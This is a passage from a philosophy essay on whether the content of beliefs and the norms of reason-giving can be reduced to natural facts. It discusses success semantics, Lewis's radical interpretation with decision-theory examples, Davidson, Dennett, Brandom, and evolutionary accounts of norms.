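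This seems right, at least for a modest notion of truth. A bee might follow a mistaken dance and come across other flowers on the way, as Papineau's monkey came across the pool. The flight would succeed even though the dance was incorrect, so the dance's correctness isn't the same thing as the flight's success. But Mann and Pain concede that Dretske and Neander do build content out of information and function, and may be open to the objection. Their defence against Hutto and Myin therefore leaves out Neander's theory, which gives Cash the clearest answer. Neander could reply that the frog's visual system either has the function of making a given response or doesn't, and that this doesn't depend on a correlation across many cases.

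Toribio separates malfunction from "mindless misrepresentation", in which nothing has broken down but the system isn't responsible for its mistake, as when a bee performs a wrong dance. Both differ from "cognitive error", for which someone can be held responsible. Ana's error may be of this last kind, since Ben could expect her to take back what she had said, and she did. Functions alone don't explain that responsibility. They might still explain what her belief was *about*, because she could be responsible for the belief even if its content didn't come from her being responsible for it.

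The demand that Mann and Pain reject concerns different ways of thinking about a single thing. Someone can believe that the evening star is bright and doubt that Venus is, although the evening star is Venus. Many philosophers explain this by saying that the two thoughts have different contents but refer to the same planet. Millikan doesn't, but Mann and Pain argue that she can explain such cases in other ways. A function theorist might say, for example, that the person has two inner states with the same content and hasn't connected them.

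That may be enough for astronomy, but it complicates the explanation of actions. Before Ben mentioned the sprinkler, Ana would have agreed that the water on the window was rain and denied that the sprinkler's spray was rain, even though the water was the sprinkler's spray. If content is only a matter of which things a state refers to, she accepted and rejected the same content. Yet only the thought she accepted gave her a reason to take the umbrella. The difference between the two thoughts would then have to lie in the inner states themselves or in how they connect to the rest of her thinking.

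## Whether the reason-giving role can be reduced to natural facts about one agent

A thought's connections to the rest of a person's thinking and acting might give the thought its content, as well as distinguish it from another thought about the same water. On this view, the practice account is right that beliefs and desires get their contents from how they make actions reasonable. But it is wrong to make content depend on other people, since a state can make an action reasonable in someone who has never given anyone a reason.

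Okrent defends a view of this kind in *Teleology, Intentionality and Acting for Reasons* and traces it to Aristotle. An iron bar responds to water vapour by rusting, more reliably than a lion responds to a buffalo, but nobody thinks that the bar perceives the vapour. Crouching helps the lion catch the buffalo, but the bar has no goal that rusting could serve. Okrent thinks that goals also explain how an animal can take a thing in one way rather than another. A lion can want poisoned meat as meat without wanting it as poison, because eating meat is part of how lions stay alive. An agent must also succeed in most of what it does, since one that kept failing would die. None of this requires language. But we still need a way to get from an animal's general success to the content of a particular belief.

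### Beliefs as conditions of success

In 1927 the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey suggested a way to make this reduction. A chicken avoids a certain kind of caterpillar after some unpleasant experiences. Ramsey proposed that we could call this behaviour a belief that the caterpillars are poisonous, because avoiding them is useful if they are poisonous and otherwise wastes food. J. T. Whyte extended the idea to all beliefs in 1990, in a theory now called success semantics. His principle, quoted in *Success semantics* (Nanay 2012), is that a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that, when the belief and any desire together cause an action, the action will fulfil that desire.

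Papineau's account of human beliefs uses the same principle, but he derives the contents of desires from their biological purposes. Whyte's account needs only facts about what a person's states would cause, so it implies that Swampman would have beliefs from the moment he formed.

One difficulty is that people act on many beliefs at once. When Ana goes to the hall stand for her umbrella, she acts on a belief about the weather and another about where the umbrella is. If the umbrella is somewhere else, she gets wet even though she was right about the rain. The usual reply, which Papineau gives, is to consider all the actions a belief would guide and to treat the contents of the beliefs involved like unknowns in simultaneous equations. The content of Ana's belief about the weather is whatever must be true, along with the contents of her other beliefs, for all these actions to succeed.

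But an action can fail even if all the beliefs behind it are true. Nanay imagines someone who rightly believes the cookies are in the kitchen cupboard but doesn't know the cupboard is locked. Whyte answers that people also act on a belief that nothing will get in their way, which in this case is false. Nanay objects that people often try things they aren't sure will work. Trying requires them not to believe there is an obstacle, which is different from believing there is none. Whyte could instead define the extra belief as whatever would, if true, make success certain. Then true beliefs guarantee success, but only by definition. Brandom had already made a similar complaint. Once the extra belief guarantees success by itself, we can no longer learn anything from the success about what the other beliefs mean.

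Nanay therefore gives up the general theory and applies Ramsey's idea only to the states that directly guide bodily movements, which he calls pragmatic representations. This is closer to Ramsey, who excluded beliefs that people express in words. Shojaeenejad (2017), in *Success Semantics*, keeps the theory general but requires only that a belief's truth make success more probable. This handles the locked cupboard case, but success is also made more probable by many facts that the belief isn't about. For example, Ana is more likely to stay dry if her umbrella has no holes, but her belief about the weather isn't about holes. González de Prado Salas (2018) argues in *Still Unsuccessful* that revised versions of the theory, including Nanay's, still fail.

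Whyte's account also risks circularity. It explains the truth of beliefs by the fulfilment of desires, because success means getting what one wants. But what fulfils a desire, on the natural view, is whatever the person's actions would bring about if her beliefs were true. Suppose that two states in Ana's head, A and D, together make her take an umbrella. A could be the belief that it is raining and D the desire to stay dry, or A could be the belief that the sun is fierce and D the desire to stay in the shade. Each pair satisfies both principles, so we can't work out from the principles alone which pair she has.

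Whyte's solution is to find some desires whose contents don't depend on beliefs. He proposes that a basic desire is fulfilled by whatever both makes it go away and encourages the person to do the same thing again when the desire returns. As *Whyte on Desire Fulfilment Conditions* points out, a pint of sour milk might end someone's desire for food, but it wouldn't encourage him to drink sour milk the next time he was hungry, so the desire isn't for sour milk.

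Fake chocolate is a harder case. If it has the taste, smell and crunch of real chocolate, it will end a desire for chocolate and encourage the person to buy more. The desire would then be for chocolate or fake chocolate, so the disjunction problem returns for desires. Whyte tried to exclude the fake by asking what would still satisfy the person if her senses improved. Anandi Hattiangadi objects that we can't say what counts as an improvement without knowing what the person wants. Defining improvement as the ability to tell more things apart wouldn't help, because most such abilities, like telling apart two subatomic particles, have nothing to do with chocolate.

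Shojaeenejad starts instead from desires for experiences, such as a chocolate-like taste. The fake supplies that taste, so it does fulfil this desire, and the person doesn't need to believe anything about what she is eating. The contents of these desires determine the contents of the simplest beliefs, which determine the contents of further desires, and so on. This seems to break the circle, but Ana's simplest desire might be to avoid the feeling of cold water on her skin, which sprinkler spray would cause just as well as rain. The difference between rain and spray has to come in at a higher level, through beliefs about what causes what.

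Success semantics also works best for people who are certain. Suppose Ida is only half confident of something, and someone offers her a bet that pays $500 if it is false and costs her nothing if it is true. She accepts, and her action succeeds if what she half believes is false. Defenders reply that the content of a partial belief is whatever would guarantee success if she held it with full confidence. *Success Semantics and Partial Belief* (2014), the source of Ida's bet, rejects this reply. A theory of content for people who are only partly confident must account for how strongly they believe things as well as what they believe.

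### The interpretation that makes most sense of a person

The American philosopher David Lewis built degrees of belief into his theory from the start. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history and what he would do in other circumstances, but nothing yet about what he believes, wants or means. Lewis asks how the physical facts determine these other facts, not how anyone could discover them. The all-knowing interpreter is only a way of dramatizing that question.

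Lewis answers that Karl's beliefs and desires are the ones assigned to him by the interpretation that best fits our common-sense theory of persons. Under his Rationalization Principle, these beliefs and desires should provide good reasons for Karl's behaviour, meaning his bare movements. The movement of Karl's fingers along a certain path counts as behaviour in this sense, but signing a cheque doesn't, because it already involves an intention.

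Lewis spells out "good reasons" using decision theory, which he regards as common sense in a systematic form. Each action has an expected utility. To calculate it, we take each state the world might be in, multiply the probability that the person gives it by how much she would value the result of the action in that state, and add up the products:

EU(*a*) = Σ *p*(*s*) *u*(*a*, *s*)

An interpretation should represent Karl as doing whatever has the highest expected utility given his own beliefs and desires. Here is one interpretation of Ana on the sprinkler morning.

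| First interpretation | Rain (probability 0.8) | Dry (probability 0.2) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 8 | 6 | 6.4 + 1.2 = 7.6 |
| Leave it | 0 | 10 | 0 + 2 = 2 |

A woman thinks it is probably raining, so she takes an umbrella. We can construct a rival interpretation by multiplying her probability of rain by ¼ and her probability of dry weather by 4, then dividing her utilities for outcomes in rain by ¼ and those for outcomes in dry weather by 4.

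| Second interpretation | Rain (probability 0.2) | Dry (probability 0.8) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 32 | 1.5 | 6.4 + 1.2 = 7.6 |
| Leave it | 0 | 2.5 | 0 + 2 = 2 |

Now Ana thinks it is probably dry, but having an umbrella in the rain matters so much to her that she takes it anyway. The expected utilities are the same as before.

This works for any number of states and actions. Choose a positive number *k*(*s*) for each state, and let *K* be the sum of all the products *k*(*s*)*p*(*s*). The new probabilities are *k*(*s*)*p*(*s*)/*K*, which add up to 1, and the new utilities are *u*(*a*, *s*)/*k*(*s*). In each product the *k*(*s*) cancels, so every action's new expected utility is its old one divided by *K*. Dividing everything by the same positive number doesn't change which action comes out on top. (In Ana's case *K* happens to be 1.)

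Ben can't find out what she thinks just by offering her a choice between a pound if it is raining and a pound if it is dry. On the first interpretation, a pound is worth 1 to her in any weather, so the bet on rain is worth 0.8 and the bet on dry weather 0.2. On the second, a pound is worth 4 in the rain and 0.25 in the dry, so the bets are worth 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 and 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. She bets on rain either way. Ben can exclude the second interpretation only by assuming that the weather doesn't affect how much she values a pound. This is a plausible assumption about her desires, but her choices don't establish it.

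*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* distinguishes two attitudes to such pairs. A constructivist thinks probabilities only summarize a person's preferences, so the two interpretations describe the same preferences with different numbers. For a realist, the interpretations attribute different states of mind, and at most one of them is right. Someone who wants to explain Ana's error can't be a constructivist about the pair, because her error was to believe falsely that it was raining, and on the second interpretation she never believed that.

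On one interpretation of Ana, she thinks rain is more likely than not, and on the other she doesn't. Choosing between them is therefore unlike choosing between Fahrenheit and Celsius, since the warmer of two days is the same on both scales. Donald Davidson, who developed his own version of radical interpretation, used that comparison for the choice between equally good interpretations. Lewis expected little indeterminacy beyond what is really there in people's minds, such as the confused desires of a compulsive thief. He thought that if more remained, we hadn't yet found all the constraints.

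Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, argue that existing forms of decision theory can't supply what is missing. Lewis and Davidson relied on Richard Jeffrey's theory. But even if Karla perfectly satisfies Jeffrey's axioms, her preferences don't settle whether she thinks it more likely that it will snow in London and she will have a successful career, or that it will snow in Copenhagen and she will have the same career. They would settle this if for every prospect there were another she liked better, but few people's preferences are like that. Other theories get definite probabilities only by using preferences that an interpreter couldn't discover from the physical facts.

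### Charity, and whether it is a norm

Lewis's Principle of Charity, another constraint, requires us to interpret Karl as believing what he ought to believe and desiring what he ought to desire. Lewis allows for Karl's different evidence, whereas a cruder version would give him our own beliefs. On Lewis's version, there must be a single method of reasoning that leads from our evidence to roughly our beliefs and from Karl's evidence to roughly his, and a common set of basic values behind his desires and ours. The match needn't be exact, since Karl's upbringing may have made him quick to generalize or fond of raw eel.

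Charity supports the first interpretation of Ana. Anyone who reasoned in the usual way from water on the window would have thought rain likely, and nobody we know values a pound sixteen times as much in the rain as in the dry. In other work Lewis also favoured interpretations on which people think about natural properties, those that mark real similarities between things. This helps to exclude "quain", but not to choose between the two tables, which are both about rain.

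The preference for natural properties isn't normative, but charity sounds normative because Lewis states it with the word "ought". He adds that we can only go by our own opinion of what Karl ought to believe, and his improved version replaces the "ought" with a similarity between Karl and us. We can read this as purely descriptive, but then it is unclear why resembling *us* should determine what Karl believes. If everyone reasoned badly, the best interpretation of a careful thinker might be one on which she reasoned badly too. Requiring the method of reasoning to be a *good* one removes this problem but makes the constraint a norm.

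The descriptive reading also requires people other than Karl. In his *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis concedes that he had stated his problem "in an unduly individualistic way", which would have been right if Karl were a unique being. But referring to others of Karl's kind doesn't introduce a practice of giving reasons, since lions also belong to a kind and have no such practice.

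Hattiangadi and Stefánsson find a further problem with the order of explanation. Charity requires Karla's beliefs to be reasonable given her evidence. To apply it, we need to know what her evidence is, which seems to require knowing the content of her experience.

Williams (2020), in *The Metaphysics of Representation*, avoids this problem by explaining content in layers. The contents of perception and action come first, from biological functions, as in Neander's theory. Beliefs and desires then have the contents assigned by the interpretation that makes the person most rational, given what she perceives and how she is disposed to act.

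Williams holds that being rational takes more than having beliefs and desires that fit together. Suppose Sally sees a tomato and picks it. We could say that she believed there was a lump of mud there and wanted some mud. That would make sense of her reaching out, but the belief is unreasonable when she is looking at a tomato, and mud is an odd thing to want. Williams therefore calls for "substantive" rationality, which requires people to respond to good reasons for believing and acting. The same requirement counts against what he calls bubble interpretations, which can fit everything a person does but on which she has almost no confidence in, and no interest in, anything beyond her immediate surroundings.

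This improves on the individual norms that Cash rejected, which let an interpreter redescribe any mistake as correct. If Ana always forgets to carry when she adds, we could say that she is correctly computing some other function. But she uses the results to pay bills and check her change, and computing that function would give her no reason to do so. It makes more sense to say that she is adding badly. So there can be a standard by which she is wrong even if nobody ever corrects her.

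But the explanation now includes facts about good reasons, which Williams doesn't try to reduce to natural facts. His theory removes the social practice from the practice account but keeps the norms. The reduction would be complete only if someone could also say, in natural terms, what makes a belief reasonable given the evidence.

### Davidson's argument against strict laws

Davidson thought that nobody could reduce the reason-giving role to natural facts, at least not in a way that would yield strict laws connecting mental states with physical ones. His main argument is in "Mental Events" (1970). When we attribute beliefs and desires to people, we have to find them largely consistent and reasonable, since otherwise we have no basis for saying they have beliefs at all. He wrote in another essay that these ideals of consistency and reasonableness have "no echo in physical theory".

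Physics has its own principles. For example, if one rod is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, then the first must be longer than the third. If our results violated this, we would conclude that we hadn't measured length. But different principles govern descriptions of people's minds, and Davidson argues that a strict law linking mental and physical descriptions would require the two kinds of description always to match.

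Suppose neuroscientists propose a law that anyone whose brain is in state N believes that it is raining. Ana's brain is in N, but she looks out at a blue sky, says that it is dry, hangs out the washing and leaves without her umbrella. By the standards we use to attribute beliefs, she doesn't believe that it is raining. The law therefore has an exception, unless we insist that she has the belief because the law implies it, in which case we are no longer talking about belief.

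Davidson held that each mental event is also a physical event, and that two people couldn't differ mentally without differing physically. But he also held that no strict laws connect mental descriptions with physical ones.

A functionalist can accept the verdict about Ana and still hope for a reduction. Functionalists define a mental state by its role, meaning what typically causes it and what it causes in combination with other states. Lewis explained how to do this without using any mental terms. He joins the common-sense platitudes about belief, desire and the rest into one long sentence, then replaces each mental term with a variable. The result is a claim that there are states related in certain ways to each other, to what happens to the person and to what her body does. The belief that it is raining is whichever state occupies its place in that pattern. On the morning of the blue sky,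 N doesn't occupy that place in Ana, so the functionalist agrees that she lacks the belief. The lack of a law about N counts against identifying the belief with N in everybody, but not against defining it by its role.

This reply seems right about strict laws. Few sciences outside physics have any, and Davidson accepted that most useful generalizations allow exceptions. But the reply only partly answers his point about ideals. The platitudes have to describe what states cause. If they describe what people usually infer, then common fallacies become part of what gives beliefs their contents. If they describe what people would infer if they reasoned well, someone has to say in causal terms what reasoning well is. Decision theory does this for choices, and its formula contains no "ought". But Ana's two tables show that the formula does not settle what she believes. Charity excludes the second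 table, and there is no agreed way to state charity without norms. A complete list of good inferences would also be hard to produce if Brandom is right that one can never list everything that would spoil them.

The functionalist can fairly say that this is a gap in the theory, not proof that the theory is impossible. Rational standards have no counterpart in physics, but they may still have one in a more complex description of the physical world. The rules of chess have no counterpart in electronics either, yet a programmer can explain in detail how a circuit comes to follow them.

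### Patterns in behaviour

Daniel Dennett's 1991 paper "Real Patterns" proposes a way to describe what an interpreter finds without appealing to ideals. It treats beliefs as part of a pattern in behaviour, and counts a pattern as real if it allows a shorter description of the data than an item-by-item list.

Suppose a row of 100 squares alternates between black and white, except that five are the wrong colour. Recording each square separately takes 100 bits, or yes-or-no answers. The description "alternating, except for these five" is shorter. Seven bits are enough to pick out any one square, so the exceptions take 35 bits, plus a few for the rule. The pattern is real even though it is imperfect, and it would be there even if nobody had noticed it. With 14 wrong squares, the exceptions alone would take 98 bits, and adding the rule would remove the saving.

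Similarly, someone who could track every particle in Ana's body might predict all her movements. But if they never thought of her as wanting to stay dry, they would miss what Ben can see at once, that taking an umbrella, waiting under an awning and staying in the car have something in common. People aren't perfectly rational, just as the squares don't alternate perfectly, but the pattern still saves a great deal of effort.

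This gives a reason, independent of what Ana ought to think, to prefer the first interpretation of her. The first interpretation requires a single value for a pound, whereas the second requires a different one for each kind of weather. But a description's length depends on the vocabulary. If a language had one short word for quain and only a long phrase for rain, descriptions that used quain would be shorter. Dennett also accepts that two people may find different patterns in the same behaviour, each with its own exceptions, and that there may be no fact about which is right. That is tolerable for a frog but harder to accept when the question is whether Ana was mistaken.

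In *Mind Ascribed* (2010), Bruno Mölder defends another form of interpretationism, on which believing something consists in being "canonically ascribable" with that belief. As Beisecker (2017) explains in *Whither Normativity?*, this theory, unlike Davidson's and Dennett's, doesn't require the person to behave in a largely rational way. Mölder also holds that we learn what beliefs are from everyday platitudes, and that beliefs have no hidden nature for brain science or metaphysics to discover.

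Beisecker likes much of this but complains that Mölder hardly mentions norms. Believers are beings we can judge to be right or wrong, on better or worse grounds. Beisecker thinks a theory that doesn't explain why we may judge them this way would be a theory of intentionality "in name only". He adds that Mölder relies on norms anyway, since something has to distinguish the ascriptions that interpreters should make from those they shouldn't.

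Mölder cannot easily avoid the last point. If natural facts about Ana determine which ascriptions are canonical, Mölder has to specify those facts and complete the reduction that Lewis attempted. If interpreters' standards determine which are canonical, the theory becomes a form of the practice account.

Beisecker's own view allows for something close to a reduction. He thinks science might describe, in physical terms, a system that would certainly have beliefs. But he thinks it couldn't define belief, because a definition must also cover what follows from having a belief, which is mainly that other people may hold the believer to certain standards. This conflates what gives a belief its content with what having that content makes appropriate, which Glüer and Wikforss rightly distinguish. A functionalist could agree that people may criticize Ana for her belief and still define the belief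 by its causes and effects.

Beisecker's argument about prediction is better. Dennett takes people's rationality as the starting point that lets us predict what they will do from their beliefs, but Beisecker suggests that it is largely a result of training. Parents and teachers correct children until they mostly do what they should, and so mostly do what others expect. If so, the pattern that Ben finds in Ana's behaviour comes partly from the practice that the middle position was meant to do without. This explanation is plausible for keeping promises and doing sums, but less plausible for the behaviour of lions, which don't ask each other for reasons.

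## Whether the norms of the practice can be reduced to natural facts

If training makes people do most of what they should, a reductionist can accept that the practice of giving reasons constitutes content, and then try to reduce the practice to natural facts. He would then not need to find the content of Ana's belief in facts about her alone. Asking, answering, nodding and frowning are all natural behaviour. If the norms of reason-giving consisted entirely in such behaviour, the practice account would itself reduce content to natural facts.

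### What people do, what they punish and what they treat as correct

The simplest proposal identifies norms with regularities in what a group does. Ana's neighbours mostly say "It's raining" only when rain is falling, and on this proposal that is enough to give them a norm of speaking this way. But many regularities aren't norms. If everyone on the street puts the kettle on at seven, someone who sleeps in hasn't done anything incorrect. A group can also make the same mistake regularly. And since any finite run of behaviour fits many patterns, the neighbours' past remarks don't show which pattern is the norm.

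An account of norms as patterns of behaviour improves if it includes how people respond when someone departs from a pattern. In *Making It Explicit*, Brandom imagines a group that beats anyone who enters a certain hut without showing the right kind of leaf. This proposal can distinguish a norm from a habit, since nobody beats the neighbour who breaks a habit by sleeping in. Sanctions can also be mild, as when Ben tells Ana that it isn't raining. And if the norm depends on what people are *disposed* to punish, it can cover cases that have never come up.

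But people sometimes punish those who have done nothing wrong. Suppose the guard at the hut is short-sighted and beats a visitor because he hasn't noticed her leaf. If acting incorrectly were just doing what the guard is disposed to punish, the visitor would have broken the norm. We could count only what guards would punish if they could see properly and were paying attention. But a guard might see the leaf clearly and still misapply the rule, and to exclude him we would have to say that he punishes people *incorrectly*.

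Some sanctions also involve norms. Instead of beating an offender, the group might bar him from a festival. We can describe this in physical terms if it means only that someone will push him away at the gate. But if it means he is no longer entitled to attend, we have explained the norm about the hut by a norm about the festival.

A reductionist could instead appeal to people's attitudes and say that a norm exists because people *treat* some actions as correct and others as incorrect. This allows for the short-sighted guard, who mistakenly treated the visitor as an offender. But the reductionist must then explain in natural terms what it is to treat an action as incorrect. If it means judging that the action is incorrect, the attitude already has content, which is what the reductionist set out to explain. If it only means being disposed to frown or reach for a stick, the guard's attitude,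 like his short-sightedness, cannot be mistaken.

### Brandom's answer and its critics

Because of difficulties like these, Brandom explains norms only by other norms. But he thinks that norms depend on people, and calls them "in some sense creatures of ours".

*Making it Implicit* (Hattiangadi 2003) sets out Brandom's account of how people create norms. On his account, an action is correct because people treat it as correct in practice, which they can do before they have any concepts. To treat someone as committed or entitled is, to begin with, to be willing to impose sanctions.

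Hattiangadi argues that this brings Brandom back to the dispositions he had rejected. Brandom imagines a community whose members have norms but no concepts yet. He says their abilities consist of reliable dispositions to respond differently to different things. Suppose two of them, John and Emma, are looking at something, and John points and says "That's red". Emma is now disposed to punish him in some circumstances and not in others. If someone later punishes John, what did he do wrong?

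John might have called an orange thing red, called something red in bad light, or spoken out of turn. Emma's dispositions could fit any of these descriptions. If she could think "that isn't red", that would settle which of them was the offence. But Brandom can't give her that thought, because he is trying to explain how creatures like her come to have thoughts. So he must either assume the intentionality he wants to explain or fall back on dispositions. Describing Emma's behaviour in normative terms, as "attributing a commitment" to John, doesn't give it more definite content.

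Gideon Rosen titled his 1997 paper on Brandom's book with a related question, "Who Makes the Rules Around Here?" Brandom answers that people make the rules by assessing each other. But if only their correct assessments count, there must already be rules that determine which assessments are correct.

Brandom could reply that he never meant to build norms out of anything simpler. He says he is explaining what one must interpret a community as doing to interpret it as talking. On this reading, Emma's community doesn't have to produce norms from sticks and frowns, because the interpreter already has norms and uses them to make sense of Emma. Lauer (2009), in *Genuine Normativity, Expressive Bootstrapping, and Normative Phenomenalism*, also defends a reading on which Brandom is neither a reductionist nor guilty of circularity, but he concedes that it requires correcting Brandom's own description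 of his project. The interpretive reply answers Hattiangadi's objection, but it makes the theory much less ambitious, because the theory no longer explains what makes others thinkers, only what we commit ourselves to when we treat them as thinkers.

Another defence compares norms with possibility and necessity. On this view, people can't have ordinary descriptive concepts unless they already understand normative ones, so a theorist may use normative concepts freely. Laurier, who credits the point to Rosen, replies that being allowed to use a concept doesn't remove the need to explain how it works. Philosophers have made great progress on possibility and necessity over the past half-century without reducing them to anything else, but Laurier sees no comparable progress on norms.

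### Cash's natural history

Cash also gives up on reduction, but in the last chapter of his thesis he offers a hypothesis about human evolution to try to explain how the practice came about. Brandom's community without concepts, by contrast, is a thought experiment.

Cash begins with cooperation. Suppose ten people can each spend 1 unit of effort keeping watch for predators, and each person's watch produces 5 units of benefit, shared equally among all ten. If everyone keeps watch, each person gains 5 and spends 1, for a net gain of 4. If one person shirks, she gains 4.5 from the other nine and spends nothing. So everyone is tempted to shirk, but if everyone did, they would all get nothing. Two people who meet repeatedly can solve this problem by cooperating only with someone who cooperates in return. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, on whose models Cash relies, found that this strategy rarely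 works in groups larger than a handful.

It helps if people can punish shirkers. In the example, any penalty above 0.5 makes people worse off if they shirk. But punishing someone can also leave the punisher worse off, so people will be tempted to leave it to others. Boyd and Richerson's solution is a "moralistic" strategy of also punishing people who fail to punish. Once nearly everyone follows this strategy, it can sustain almost any behaviour, even one that does no good. Suppose a group punished everyone who went without a feather, and wearing one left the wearer 1 unit worse off and benefited nobody. A penalty above 1 would still keep people wearing feathers.

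Cash takes from Haugeland the idea that norms arise when creatures copy their neighbours and suppress variation. Their dispositions then form stable clusters, and these clusters are the first norms. The creatures don't need to know what the norms are. Groups with useful practices outcompete other groups, and new members learn the practices much faster than genes could spread them. Over many generations, selection also favours individuals who are good at learning such practices. (Biologists call this the Baldwin effect, and unlike Lamarck's theory it doesn't require anyone to inherit what their parents learned.)

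Many biologists have doubted that natural selection acts on groups. George Williams argued in the 1960s that behaviour that seems to help the group often benefits the individual or its relatives. A monkey that gives an alarm call, for example, may reach safety first in the resulting confusion. Cash replies that group selection has since become respectable again. But much of his history doesn't depend on it, because punishment can keep a norm in place within a single group. Competition between groups is needed mainly to explain why useful norms became more common than useless ones.

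Moving from norms in general to the norms of attributing beliefs is the harder step. Cash follows John Krebs and Richard Dawkins, who argued that animals use signals to manipulate each other more than to share information. An animal that can see through another's signal has an advantage. Without vouching for its truth, Cash tells a story about a young chimpanzee that finds food in a box while a bully is watching. The young chimpanzee closes the lid and walks away as if the box were empty. The bully hides, waits for the young chimpanzee to come back, and takes the food.

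An animal could keep track of others by learning which of their responses follow which events. If eight kinds of event each led to the same seven responses, it would have to remember 8 × 7 = 56 connections. If it instead gave the other animal a label, which we might translate as "knows there is food in the box", it would need only 15 connections, eight from events to the label and seven from the label to responses. The psychologist Andrew Whiten suggested that mental states first entered animals' dealings with each other as labels of this kind. Cash thinks that at this stage the labels were only causally associated with what other animals had seen and would do, and had no content.

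Once many members of a group could use such labels, they could also take advantage of being labelled by others. Someone who wanted to help a friend find berries could mime eating and point, expecting the friend to work out why she was doing it. Gestures that were easy to understand would spread and become conventional. People would also use them to deceive, and would then need to defend themselves against accusations of deceit. When two people disagreed about what one of them had been trying to do, they needed public words for intentions and beliefs, and shared standards for using those words. Cash thinks the practice of giving reasons began this way, with language and the attribution of mental states developing together and each making the other more useful. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon had argued that symbolic language came first, but Cash thinks this can't be right, because understanding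 what people say requires working out why they are saying it.

### What a history leaves out

If Cash's history is right, it explains why people enforce norms, why norms persist even when they are useless, and why people who can attribute beliefs to each other do better than people who can't. It would also remove the suspicion that the practice account needs something supernatural, because every step involves ordinary animals under ordinary selection pressures.

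A reductionist will ask what the first norm for talking about rain consisted in. If it was only a cluster of dispositions, as the account taken from Haugeland suggests, then Cash has offered a reduction after all, and it faces the problem of Emma and John. If it was something more, the history doesn't show what. Early speakers punished people who called out "rain" on dry days, but they would have behaved the same way if the word had meant *quain*.

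Cash doesn't answer because he thinks a reduction is impossible, since it would require physical facts to justify a normative property. But a reductionist doesn't have to justify anything. An anthropologist could say exactly what it takes for the feather rule to be in force in a community while thinking the rule ridiculous. Cash rightly separates explaining how the rule arose from showing that people ought to follow it. But when he argues against reduction, he treats a third task, saying what it takes for the rule to be in force, as if it were the task of showing that people ought to follow it.

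The reductionist could also appeal to Cash's history. If people kept correcting each other's talk of rain because this helped them prepare for rain, then the practice of correcting has a selected function, and being quain played no part in its selection. This might give the norm a definite content. But Boyd and Richerson's result makes the suggestion less promising. A norm can survive just because people punish those who break it, and then its benefits don't explain why it persists. The suggestion would work best for words like "rain", where mistakes do harm whatever other people think.

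In *Normativity and Judgement*, Papineau (1999) offers reductionists a different kind of help by comparing norms for thoughts with norms for cars. "You ought to tune your car" is often short for "you ought to tune your car if you want it to go fast". He grants that the "ought" in the longer sentence still needs explaining, but points out that it is no more puzzling for thoughts than for cars. This doesn't help a reductionist who has accepted the practice account, because the longer sentence mentions what a person wants. If norms are supposed to explain how wants get their contents, those norms can't depend on wants that already have contents.

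More recent accounts of how norm-following evolved disagree about where it started. In *A Natural History of Human Morality* (2016), Michael Tomasello argues that early humans who foraged together came to share standards for how anyone should perform a given role. In an experiment by Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), three-year-olds who had learned a new game protested when a puppet played it differently. Jonathan Birch suggests in *Toolmaking and the Evolution of Normative Cognition* (2021) that the first standards were the ones skilled toolmakers used to guide and correct their own work. Cecilia Heyes argues in *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2024) that people acquire much of their ability to think about norms from their culture, through general learning processes they share with other animals.

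Birch's suggestion is awkward for Cash because it puts an individual's corrections of her own work before punishment by others. But it doesn't show that an individual can set a standard for what her *thoughts* are about. A toolmaker who strikes a stone badly gets a useless flake whatever she thinks of it, but nothing similar happens to someone who thinks "rain" when she should have thought "quain".

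In *A Pluralistic Framework for the Psychology of Norms* (2022), Evan Westra and Kristin Andrews start from normative regularities, their term for patterns of conformity that a community maintains socially. This definition does not assume any particular psychology, so researchers can look for norms in other species without first deciding what the animals think. It is good for that purpose, but it assumes that there is a fact about which pattern the community is maintaining.

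### Whether normative talk describes anything

All these attempts assume that if Ana's belief really is incorrect, some fact makes it so. Heras-Escribano and de Pinedo-García (2018), in *Naturalism, non-factualism, and normative situated behaviour*, reject this assumption. They focus mainly on things people do without reflection, such as keeping the right distance from others in a lift. If the claim that someone is standing too close has to describe a fact, it seems we must believe in strange non-natural facts, reduce the claim to a scientific one, or admit that we aren't entitled to make it. They think the claim can be true without describing anything. So although they accept that everything that exists is natural, they don't need to find a place for norms among the things that exist.

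Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo make the same point about talk of the mind in an earlier paper, *Enactivism, action and normativity* (2015). When Ben says that Ana believed it was raining, he is placing what she did in a framework that makes sense of it, not describing her behaviour or something inside her. Describing is only one use of language, along with evaluating, giving orders and joking. Sellars similarly begins his remark about the space of reasons, which O'Shea (2009) quotes in *Naturalism and Normativity*, by denying that calling a state "knowing" describes it empirically.

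Heras-Escribano and de Pinedo-García give two arguments. The first is that we can't fully explain what people do without normative words. They distinguish succeeding from acting correctly, since people can do either without the other. A chess player who cheats by moving a piece while her opponent looks away may win, but she hasn't won correctly, and a list of causes would explain only how the pieces got where they are. This shows that normative words are useful, but they could still be descriptive. Biologists also need the word "predator" to describe animals such as lions.

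They also argue that looking for facts behind norms is a version of the fallacy of inferring an "ought" from an "is". That is a fair objection to someone who claims to *deduce* what Ana ought to believe from facts about her neighbours. But a reductionist can claim instead that a norm's being in force *is* a certain natural fact, just as water is H₂O, although nobody could deduce that from the meaning of "water".

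A non-descriptive theory also faces a familiar difficulty with longer sentences, which Peter Geach raised against similar theories of moral language. Someone might say "If Ana believed that it was raining, she hadn't looked at the pavement". The speaker leaves open whether Ana had the belief, so he isn't evaluating her or making sense of anything she did. Yet the words "Ana believed that it was raining" seem to mean the same here as when Ben asserts them, and the theory has to explain how. Such a theory also changes the practice account a great deal. If no fact about Ana consists in her believing that it is raining, the norms of reason-giving have nothing to constitute, and the question of where her belief gets its content hardly arises.

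Heras-Escribano and colleagues hold that norms are essentially social. Some enactivists, who explain minds by how organisms keep themselves going in their environments, disagree. They point out that a bacterium moves towards higher concentrations of sugar and would probably die if it didn't, and conclude that it sets and follows a norm of its own. Heras-Escribano and colleagues answer with Wittgenstein's point that a creature without a community can't distinguish following a rule from only thinking that it does. They seem right about rules, but the enactivists are right that sugar is good for the bacterium whatever anyone thinks. This benefit gives us a standard for judging the bacterium's movements, but it doesn't show that the bacterium follows a rule.

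### Creatures that give no reasons

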